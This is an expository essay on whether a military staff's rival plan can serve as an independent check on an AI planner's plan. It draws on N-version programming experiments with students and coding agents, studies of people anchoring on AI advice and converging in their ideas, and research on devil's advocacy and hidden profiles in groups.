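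Their table of joint failures across the two universities also shows how much the coincident-failure ratio varies between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program, which failed 936 times in all, failed on all 323 of those cases. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together about 0.3 times, so this pair's ratio is more than 1,000. Another Virginia program failed 1,149 times and another Irvine program 9,656 times, but they failed together on only 15 cases, compared with 11 expected by chance, for a ratio of about 1.4.

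### Shared faults without a faulty text

The experimenters found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding can make the answer wrong in borderline cases. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle at one of them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and it made the first program fail every time it made the second fail.

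Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same cases. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two of them fail on the same case only eight times. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced each failure to its cause and also found apparently different mistakes whose failures were correlated, because certain special inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Two plans could therefore fail in the same situations even if someone comparing them found no common errors of reasoning.

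Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults to students' misunderstandings of geometry or computer arithmetic, and none to the specification. If they are right, a headquarters' staff and its AI planner could fail together even with a perfectly worded problem statement, because parts of the problem are hard however it is worded. But the experiment can't show how much the specification contributed, because everyone worked from the same one. Shape of Code reports no known published study that has measured the share of common mistakes caused by using a single specification.

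According to Bishop, though, most of the early experiments traced their common faults mainly to incomplete or ambiguous specifications. In one experiment with reactor protection software, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but hardly any of the specification faults, which made up 10 of the 18 faults that remained. In an experiment with teams in England, Norway and Finland, comparing the finished programs revealed seven faults, all caused by gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of the seven appeared in only one program, because the teams had read the unclear passages differently. A vague problem statement may therefore align two planners less than a clear but wrong one would.

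The launch problem may also exaggerate the effect. Bishop points out that its specification contains many "or" conditions, which are true if any one of several things is true. If a program misjudges one group of radar points, the error stays hidden as long as another group meets the condition. Errors in different programs therefore tend to show up on the same inputs, where nothing else hides them. By Bishop's analysis, this masking alone can raise joint failures to ten or a hundred times the rate expected if the programs failed independently, and he thinks the launch problem could be close to a worst case. Plans can mask errors in a similar way. For example, a flawed estimate of bridge-building time does no harm to either of two plans unless the enemy is strong enough to interfere, in which case it harms both.

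### The dispute over the experiment

The result annoyed the method's promoters. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to invent the method, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested it properly. They described the method as a rigorous process with rules for isolating teams and controlling communication, and called the experiment a casual classroom exercise. They thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few and the six-page specification was too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a proper process would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

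In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point. They said they had followed the method as Avizienis published it, and that some of their programmers had worked 3,000 miles apart without knowing of each other. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 test cases, and the average failure rate was lower than in any UCLA experiment that had published one. In response to the complaint about using students, they noted that a program by an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that caused failures coinciding with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

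The specification in UCLA's flight-control experiment ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ. Likewise, the more of the solution a higher headquarters writes into its order, the fewer misunderstandings there will be, but the more alike the plans will become.

The critics also said that their own flight-control experiment had given different results, with only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that this was a count of faults, and that nobody had tested whether those programs failed on the same inputs. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later collected data on shared failures from 20 other programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

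The critics had no data to contradict the result on independence. Their conjecture about process has held up better. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment with a stricter process, in which eleven of twelve programs had no known fault after two rounds of acceptance tests, and no specification faults remained. After just the first round, an average group of three programs was about 13 times as reliable as a single one. Good procedure seems to make shared faults rarer, mostly by making all faults rarer, but it has not made the remaining failures independent.

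### The same specification, given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models inside software that lets them write, run and correct programs. They gave the agents the 1986 specification word for word. Five software packages (including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini), 23 models and three programming languages made 69 combinations, each of which made one attempt at the program. Of these attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases and went on to a million more test cases. Most of the rejected attempts never delivered the required program.

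The agents did better than the students had, and 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 cases, where 115 would be expected if failures were independent (the test statistic was 29.2). That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times in 1986. Much of this apparent improvement comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. By chance alone, it would fail together with other programs about 85 times, which accounts for most of the 115. Taken separately, the Rust programs and the Pascal programs each had 419 joint failures, where independence predicts 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

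Python also had 419. There were only 429 such cases in total, so programs in the three languages must have failed on nearly the same ones. Changing the language therefore made almost no difference. Among pairs of programs in different languages that each failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Changing the software package helped a little. Failures were identical in 65% of pairs of programs from the same package and 55% of pairs from different packages. The share of pairs whose failures had no positive correlation rose from 12% to 32% when the packages differed. The choice of package also affected whether a program failed at all, as none of the eleven accepted Codex programs ever failed. Ron and colleagues had only one program from each combination, so rerunning the agents could easily change these differences, and newer models have appeared since.

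In the largest shared fault, many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points, although two of the fifteen conditions require the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the circle through all three points is much larger, so the program wrongly reports that the points do not fit. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which allows either of two equivalent ways to measure an angle. The two give different answers once the computer rounds.

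Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors go back to weaknesses in the specification. Their list of faults supports a more cautious claim, that the errors cluster where the specification is hard *or* ambiguous. The circle mistake is an error of geometry, much like the students' forgotten straight line, and a clearer sentence might or might not have prevented it. The angle fault shows how difficult it is to tell the two causes apart. It closely resembles the cosine mistake, which Knight and Leveson attributed to the students' weak grasp of numerical analysis, but forty years later other researchers read a similar slip as a flaw in the text. A headquarters can use the pattern without settling the cause, because a sentence of the order that several separately drafted plans get wrong needs attention whether the fault lies in the wording or with the planners.

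### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single problem may be unusual. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models, mostly small or medium-sized, solved each problem in five languages and under three kinds of prompt, five times for each combination. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and checked whether the rest failed the same tests more often than chance would predict.

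On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs did so to a statistically significant degree. On edge cases, such as the largest input that the rules allow, 71.8% did. The calculation treats all tests within each group as equally hard, so some of the correlation it finds comes from hard inputs, as the covariance model predicts. The models need not have shared any peculiar habit to produce that part of the correlation, though the consequence is the same for someone who relies on the programs.

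In the study, two programs by different models had less correlated failures than two by the same model, and the difference was about twice as large on edge cases. The language mattered less, and the prompt hardly mattered, even though one of the three prompts asked for unconventional or creative solutions. A staff officer who tells the AI planner to "think differently" will therefore probably get a second answer that is of little use as a rival option.

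Differences in how programs failed were also a poor guide to whether their errors were independent. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 partly correct programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it.

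They argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because the text is precise and only one behaviour is correct, so programs that fail together here will also fail together in messier work. This is plausible when failures come from shared habits of reasoning, but less convincing when they come from vague instructions, which led the three European teams to make different mistakes.

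### What voting still gained

Extra versions are still useful. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and let the majority decide each case. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Groups of three helped the 1986 programs even more, cutting the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004 by Knight and Leveson's figures.

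The gain came mainly from outvoting unusual mistakes. The program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other 47 programs averaged only 173. In a group of three, the other two could usually overrule it. Voting helped less with the circle mistake because so many programs made it. If two members of a group had it, the group failed about as often as either would have alone, and the worst groups failed 419 times. Similarly, a rival option in a headquarters should protect well against a blunder that only the machine would make, but poorly against a mistake that most competent planners would make.

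Groups also varied around the average, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three in the 1986 data were considerably less reliable than some single programs. In the contest study, votes of five raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. No mixture of models beat the best single one, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% on its own. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise testing the strongest model alone before paying for several. That advice is harder for a headquarters to follow, because it rarely knows in advance which planner is strongest.

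### What a program has that a plan lacks

All of these results depend on knowing when an answer is wrong. The experimenters had a reference program or a set of checked answers, and they could run each program many times. A headquarters never learns for certain whether the plan it rejected would have worked, so even a long war would give only patchy data on joint failure. The experiments also compare students with students and machines with machines. The 1986 and 2026 programs answer the same specification, but neither team ran human-written and agent-written programs side by side, which would have shown how far they share faults.

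Voting works only if sound answers can match. Two correct launch programs give the same 241 results, but two sound plans may have almost nothing in common. A headquarters with one machine plan and one staff plan has no majority anyway. Bishop describes a mild form of the problem in railway signalling. When two trains approach each other's path, it may be equally safe to stop either one, so the versions have to agree on a consistent set of signals rather than vote on each signal separately. Similarly, three staffs that voted separately on the site, the hour and the leading unit could choose tanks to lead at a site where only boats can cross.

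Versions can still be compared without a vote. Bishop reports that experimenters found 31 of 33 faults in one set of programs by running different versions against each other and investigating every disagreement. A commander can likewise use disagreements between planners to find which facts to check. But this won't reveal a mistake that all the planners make, because they won't disagree about it.

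The experiments also don't test for a wrong specification, which may be the worst harm a shared problem statement can do. In all of them, a program counts as correct if it meets the specification. If the launch specification had listed the wrong fifteen conditions, a perfect program would have fired at the wrong objects, and the experimenters would have recorded no failure. Bishop warns that heavy reliance on diverse software may bring only "high conformity to the wrong specification". Two flawless plans for crossing a river would likewise count as two successes, even if the real task was to close the roads on the far side.

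## Experiments on people who have seen an AI's answer

The programmers and coding agents in those experiments never saw each other's work, so only the problem itself could link their mistakes. Officers writing a rival option can often see what the AI planner has proposed, which gives the AI's errors another way to enter the staff's plan. In what psychologists call anchoring, a first answer pulls later judgements towards it, even when people know the answer is doubtful. Experiments since 2024 have tested how strongly an AI's answer anchors people, whether it also narrows their ideas, and how much of the effect remains once the AI is gone. A team in an Army War College wargame anchored on a flawed plan, but the controlled experiments all come from outside the military.

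### Estimates that move towards the machine's

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to do this for 20 images. Two weeks later, the same experts judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second limit per image for half of the images. The AI was a working system that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

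The AI's estimates helped on average. Without time pressure, the experts' estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and by 11.7 with the AI. Their revised estimates were close to a weighted average of their own earlier figure (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). Time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. The experts could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but bad advice still influenced them. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own, and 0.30 when it was further away.

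Some of these shifts mattered clinically, because one common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements (7%), an expert followed the AI from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but under it the estimates in those cases were off by 27.8 points instead of 19.4.

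The weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group made a second estimate without the AI. An expert who looks at an image again may come closer to the truth, and so to a good AI's estimate, without being influenced by it. This objection applies less to the weight of 0.30 for poor advice, but it still applies. Giving advice a weight of about a half can also be reasonable, since that is the best policy when the adviser is as accurate as you are and their errors are unrelated to yours.

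Even sensible use of advice is a problem for a rival option, though, because it can make an officer's estimate more accurate but less useful as a check. In the earlier example, the staff and the AI planner independently estimated the number of defenders on the southern bank. Each estimate had a typical error of 200 soldiers, and their average had a typical error of 141. Suppose instead that the staff sees the machine's figure first and gives it a weight of 45%. The staff's typical error falls to 142, but is now correlated with the machine's at 0.63. If the commander averages the two figures as before, she counts the machine's figure twice, and her typical error is 155, compared with 142 if she used the staff's figure alone.

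Experts with more experience relied less on the AI, by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each step up in years of practice. The experts felt surer of their judgements with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more in the cases where they felt surest.

### The order in which people see things

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether an AI's summary influences people more when they see it before the material it summarises. They recruited 278 people in the United States to judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as purchases for a friend. Some participants saw an AI summary of customer reviews and then four actual reviews, and the others saw the reviews first. The researchers edited the summaries to give each product a favourable and an unfavourable version covering the same features, and combined these with favourable or unfavourable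 reviews. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after every step.

The AI summary moved people's attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews, but by only 0.4 points when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence in either order, and when the two sources conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. People could therefore reverse a first impression from the AI, as long as they went on to read the reviews. In ordinary life, people often don't read the underlying material. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people who see an AI summary above their search results are less likely to click on any of the links.

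The result may have little to do with AI. The experiment had no human-written summary for comparison, and any one-paragraph summary might add little after four full reviews, which contain more detail. Whether or not the effect is specific to AI, headquarters officers who read patrol reports before an AI digest of them will probably give the digest less weight than officers who read the digest first.

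People were also bad at noticing the influence. In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had moved them more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. An officer's sincere assurance that the AI's plan did not affect hers is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

### Losing the option of not knowing

During mission analysis, a staff is supposed to separate what it knows from what it assumes. If nobody knows how strong the southern bank is, the staff should record that and perhaps send a patrol, but an AI planner's answer can keep the staff from noticing that this information is missing.

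*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose the questions and the model so that the AI's answers were almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

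People did not notice that the AI was unreliable. It would have been reasonable to stop saying "I don't know" if they had a reliable source. In an experiment that also measured accuracy and confidence, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 points to 76.

The researchers then paid participants ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before each question. Participants consulted the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% among people who faced the same stakes without AI. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not anyone had asked for it. People declined 1% of the questions without stakes and 7% with them, while the groups without AI declined 35% and 39%. An officer could lose the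 habit of flagging gaps simply because the planning software fills in a box.

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no stakes | 32% | 2% |
| AI on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| AI shown automatically, no stakes | 35% | 1% |
| AI shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

The fall in accuracy should not be read as a forecast for AI planners, because Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak model. Stronger models, such as GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly, but all three that they tried failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle that a character drives in an Italian comedy. The experiment is most informative about questions like that one, which neither the model nor the person can answer. The strength of the hidden force on the southern bank is another example. A staff working alone might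 write "strength unconfirmed", but a staff that has seen the AI's figure is more likely to write that figure.

### How a shared model narrows ideas

A rival option needs different ideas as well as separate estimates. In the best-known early experiment on AI and ideas, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write short stories with no AI help, with one idea from an AI, or with a choice of five. The AI made individual stories more creative but also more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reproduces the similarity scores, which averaged 90.0 for writers without AI and were 0.87 higher with one AI idea and 0.72 higher with five. The effect is small but statistically clear.

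Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) found something similar among people doing a visual design task, according to the survey *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025). Participants who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied and less original designs than those who used Google's image search or no aid at all. They often copied elements of the generated pictures. Designers call this fixation, the tendency of an example to limit the alternatives people then explore.

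*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) objects that participants in such experiments often have no reason to stand out, so they take the first suggestion and finish early, and that many of the set-ups allow little back-and-forth with the AI. This is a fair objection, since a staff officer has far better reasons to care about the result. But she also has a deadline, and in the film experiments payment reduced people's reliance on the AI without eliminating it.

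Experiments on people are slow, and each covers only one model and one way of using it. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, therefore propose a way to predict how far a shared model will make people's ideas overlap before anyone uses it. They collect ideas from people working without AI and ideas from repeated runs of the model on the same task. Within each set, they measure how similar two ideas are on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculate a diversity ratio:

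ρ = (1 − average similarity of the model's ideas) / (1 − average similarity of people's ideas)

A ratio of 1 means that the model's ideas are as varied as people's, and a lower ratio means that they are less varied. In slogans for a new phone, the average similarity was about 0.60 between two human slogans and about 0.93 between two by GPT-5.4. The ratio is therefore (1 − 0.93)/(1 − 0.60), or roughly 0.18. The model's excess crowding, Δ, is the difference between the two similarities, which is 0.33. If X other people use the same model, Azad and Baten estimate the chance of at least one extra overlap as 1 − e^(−XΔ). For the slogans, that is 28% with one other user and 96% with ten.

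The ratio was below 1 for all three models tested on all three tasks (slogans, short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects), but how far below depended on the measure. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's unusual uses, the ratio was 0.31 when the researchers compared the meaning of whole answers, but 0.72 when they checked only whether two answers named the same use. Much of the narrowness was evidently in how the model expressed its ideas. For military plans, the second, stricter measure is the useful one, since two differently worded orders can send the division across the same ford.

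The framework also uses only the model's output to predict how much people's answers will overlap. People reject suggestions, edit them and add their own, so the figures are better used as a warning than as a forecast. A headquarters could apply the method with little effort by running its AI planner fifty times on an old order and comparing the spread with that of plans officers wrote without it. Fifty runs were enough for stable estimates in Azad and Baten's tasks.

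Narrowness also depends on how people prompt the model. When Azad and Baten told the models to answer as people with various personalities, the ratio rose in eight of nine cases, and for GPT-5.4's slogans it rose from 0.18 to about 0.93. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) found that newer models, varied personas and pooling the output of several companies' models all brought the diversity of ideas for student products closer to the human level. In the 2025 rerun of the story experiment, writers who received ideas from varied AI personas wrote stories that were no more alike than those of writers who had no AI. The rerun had only 97 writers in all, but its estimates are about two standard errors or more below the original ones, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

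These results seem to conflict with the programming contest study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a prompt for unconventional solutions hardly reduced shared failures. Both can be true, because it is fairly easy to make a model's ideas look different from one another but much harder to make them fail in different situations. A commander needs a rival option that fails in different situations from the AI's plan.

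### When the AI asks questions

AI does not always narrow people's ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people in Britain for new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras or sensors. In one group, the AI (GPT-4.1) asked questions and offered analogies, and the participants developed their ideas themselves. In other groups, the AI gave concrete suggestions, rewrote the participant's idea, or served as an ordinary chatbot that participants could use freely. A control group had no AI. Four innovation specialists from a carmaker rated the quality of the ideas. The researchers measured diversity as the distance in meaning between each idea and the average of the others in its group.

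| What the AI did | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 |
| Made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 |
| Rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 |

Ideas were 0.76 standard deviations more diverse with the questioning AI than with the rewriting AI, a fairly large effect. They were also about 0.4 standard deviations more diverse than the ideas of people with no AI, based on the published averages. Compared with the participants' first ideas, the pool became more diverse after questioning and less diverse after rewriting.

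Maier and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 640 people, who invented products for students. Questions again led to more diverse ideas than rewriting in a single step, but by only 0.39 standard deviations, and they were not clearly better than rewriting in several steps. Suggestions, which had done poorly with car parts, now left ideas much more diverse than rewriting did, and people who used the ordinary chatbot had more diverse ideas than people who answered questions. The finding that ideas converge when a model rewrites them in a single step therefore held up, but it is less certain whether questions are especially good for diversity.

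Even the convergence could be partly a matter of style. The rewriting AI wrote the text that most of its users submitted, and texts by one author tend to resemble each other even when they propose different things. Maier and colleagues suspect that some of the chatbot's users strayed from the task, which may explain the chatbot's good result.

The conversations do suggest why questions might help. The researchers read twenty from each AI group. 90% of participants with the rewriting AI accepted the new version without adding anything, while everyone in the sample with the questioning AI added something substantial. One person had proposed using a car's cameras for video calls, learned from the AI that the cameras also work in the dark, and ended up with a system for spotting threats. Participants rated the mental effort of working with the questioning AI at 60 out of 100, compared with 41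 for the rewriting AI.

An AI planner might therefore help a staff write a rival option by asking questions, such as what would happen if the southern bank were stronger than the map shows. But whoever chooses the questions also influences the framing. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) argues that a person can do most of the work herself and still accept the AI's version of the problem and its criteria for a good answer. The argument is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it exposes a limit of the diversity experiments, which compare ideas within a fixed task. If the AI asks only how the division could cross the river, twenty officers may propose twenty different crossings and score well on diversity, even though none of them proposes closing the roads with artillery.

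### What remains when the AI is gone

Officers who plan with an AI tool every day may still follow its patterns when they work without it. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested for such an effect on ideas in two experiments with a total of 1,100 people. In one, participants thought of unusual uses for three everyday objects in turn. Some saw a list of ideas from GPT-4o, some saw a list of strategies for finding ideas, and some saw neither. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute before doing the same task for a new object without help.

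Earlier help from the AI did not make people more original or more productive on their own. In some cases their ideas were less original and more alike, and the lasting similarity came from the strategies. The second experiment used puzzles in which one word links three others. People scored higher while they had the AI, but those who had received guidance did worse alone than people who had never had any. An AI that teaches a method can therefore have a larger lasting effect than one that gives answers, so an AI tutor at a staff college might not be harmless. However, Kumar and colleagues' strategies were fixed lists, and Maier and colleagues did not test whether their more interactive questions had any lasting effect.

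Experiments with a one-minute delay give little evidence about effects over a career. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 students through a week of creative tasks and tested them again thirty days later. ChatGPT made its users more creative on each of the five days they had it. When they worked without it on the seventh day and again after a month, their performance was back at its starting level, but their ideas were still more alike than those of students who had never used it. The result needs repeating because the sample was small and this is the main evidence that narrowing can last for weeks.

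Whether people pick up a machine's particular mistakes matters even more for shared failures. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, discuss a medical training study by Vicente and colleagues in which trainees practised with an AI that made one systematic error. The trainees repeated the error when they later worked without the AI. They were also slightly more accurate on the kinds of case the AI had got right, so someone checking their overall scores might have concluded that the training had done no harm.

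The same review warns against treating every drop in unaided performance as damage. People usually do worse when they lose a useful tool, and this does not show that using it changed them. The review cites observational evidence that doctors found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after a period of routine work with AI, but also an experiment in which people who practised writing with AI later wrote better alone. In another medical study, the lasting effects depended on how the AI gave support, particularly on whether trainees learned after each case if they had been right. That is discouraging for military planners, who seldom find out whether a rejected plan would have worked.

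### The case for blind drafting

The experiments support blind drafting, because people cannot anchor on an AI answer they have not seen. The alternatives to blind drafting are weak. Expertise reduced anchoring among the pathologists but did not eliminate it, and financial incentives did the same for the film questions. The shoppers often did not know that the AI had influenced them. An instruction to keep an open mind is unlikely to work better than expertise or financial incentives.

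The results also indicate that a blind draft should include a problem statement, because officers who write options within the machine's framing have already accepted its most important choice. The draft should also include the staff's own figures for things like enemy strength, since these shift most easily, and a list of what the staff does not know, written before the machine supplies answers. If officers must use a machine-made digest of reports, they should read some of the original reports first.

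Once the draft is complete, the staff should look at the machine's plan. The AI made the pathologists more accurate on average, and a staff that never saw its output would lose that benefit. Officers can revise a copy of their draft and keep the original, so the commander has both the staff's separate view and its better-informed one. She should treat only the original as a second opinion. If she reads the revised version as separate confirmation, she counts the machine's view twice, like the commander who averaged the two garrison estimates.

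Lack of time is the main practical obstacle to a blind draft. The pathologists relied on the AI more when they had only ten seconds, and a staff under pressure will be tempted to skip the blind draft just when the AI's plan would anchor them most. A short draft with a problem statement, two sketched options and a list of unknowns would probably keep much of the benefit. The size of that benefit is a guess, because no experiment described here compared whole plans by staffs that had seen a machine's plan with those by staffs that had not.

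In the river example, suppose that a staff that sees the AI planner's plan adopts it in 30% of missions, a figure invented for illustration, and otherwise plans as it would have done alone. Both plans then fail in 58 missions out of a thousand. Blind drafting cuts this to 38, which is worth a few hours' work, but if the two plans failed independently, both would fail in only 11. Nearly all of the remaining double failures come from deceived sensors, and controlling who reads which plan first won't correct the map. Blind drafting also doesn't remove the effects of doctrine and training. If officers have spent years learning from the AI planner, they may already share some of its errors before they start drafting.

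## Experiments on assigned opposition and unshared information in groups

A commander who orders a rival option is telling her staff to argue against the AI planner's plan, whether or not any of them doubts it. Management researchers and psychologists have studied assigned disagreement for decades. They have also studied a related weakness, that groups often fail to discuss a fact only one member knows. Most participants were students and some were managers. None of the experiments described here used a military staff.

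### Attacking the plan or building another

In devil's advocacy, a person or team tries to show why a proposed plan would fail. In dialectical inquiry, the critics identify the plan's assumptions, build a counter-plan on the opposite assumptions, and then debate the two plans. The management researcher Cosier points out that only dialectical inquiry requires people to specify an alternative course of action. An order to write a rival option falls between the two methods, because it requires a counter-plan, but the staff can write one without identifying what the AI's plan assumes.

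Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with consensus, in which a group talks until it agrees. The groups analysed a business case, and judges scored their assumptions and recommendations. Groups using either method scored higher than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. The consensus groups were more satisfied with the experience.

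Later experiments support the advantage of dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy over consensus, but their results differ on which of the two is better. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, had fast-advancing middle managers use the methods repeatedly. Both again led to better decisions than consensus, with no difference between them. Managers who used either one reconsidered their own assumptions more than those in consensus groups, but accepted their group's decision less. With practice, the groups decided better and faster. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a loosely defined planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions.

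Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, found that groups using dialectical inquiry did better in a computer business game, but the measure was how much each group spent on factories and research. A group that spends more has not necessarily planned better, and only two groups of managers used each method.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis is usually cited for the claim that these methods improve group decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, accept the claim but doubt the usual explanation, which credits dissent. Both methods also structure the discussion, and this could account for some of the improvement.

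### Role-players and real dissenters

An officer whose job is to oppose a plan may privately agree with it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether this matters, and she describes one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Each believed she was exchanging messages with three others, but the experimenters had written all the messages in advance. One of the supposed members argued for a high award, either because she believed in it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and her arguments were the same in both cases. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in defence of their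 original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tried to make the role-player as credible as possible in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. In one version, everyone knew the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing, so she differed from the sincere dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to argue it. Even so, only the sincere dissenter led participants to think of more solutions to the management problem they were discussing. Nemeth suspects that people engage less with someone playing a part because they can't persuade that person to change an assigned position.

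This result is weaker evidence about military staffs than it may seem. The fixed script isolates the effect of the label, but it also keeps the devil's advocate from looking for objections that nobody has thought of, which is the most useful part of the role. Nemeth and colleagues also counted individuals' ideas and did not test whether a group chose a better plan. Outside the laboratory, role-players probably also argue badly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to argue for points they did not believe, and suggests AI agents as a substitute. It also cites an experiment in which a language model playing devil's advocate improved group decisions under certain conditions. In a headquarters, however, the substitute might run on the same model as the AI planner and miss the same flaws.

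*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement within a group of three countered this tendency better than devil's advocacy did. The two may also work together. In Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate became less inclined to put money into a failing course of action. A commander therefore has a reason to find out who already doubts the AI's plan before she assigns anyone to oppose it.

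### Facts that only one member knows

A staff may hold information that the AI planner lacks, such as a patrol report or something a prisoner said. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, showed how easily groups lose such information. The table adapts one of their examples to the river crossing. There are seven reasons to cross in the north (1 to 7) and four to cross in the south (a to d), all equally convincing.

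| Officer | Reasons for the north | Reasons for the south | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 1, 2, 3 | a, b, c, d | South |
| Engineers | 1, 4, 5 | a, b, c, d | South |
| Supply | 1, 6, 7 | a, b, c, d | South |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | a, b, c, d | North |

If the officers vote, the south wins unanimously, although their combined knowledge favours the north. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Discussion could correct the mistake, but Stasser and Titus expected that it often wouldn't, because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up and people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

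Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose each officer mentions each fact she knows with a probability of 40%. A reason that all three know then comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), and a reason that only one knows comes up 40% of the time. An officer who began with three reasons for the north will hear, on average, 1.6 of the four others that her colleagues hold. She ends with 4.6 reasons for the north against four for the south, and may change her mind. But if officers mention facts against their own preference only 20% of the time, she hears just 0.8 of the four, ends with 3.8, and stays with the south. An AI planner that reads only the shared feed widens the gap between shared and private facts. If it mentions shared facts as often as an officer does, each one comes up 87% of the time, while private facts come up no more often than before.

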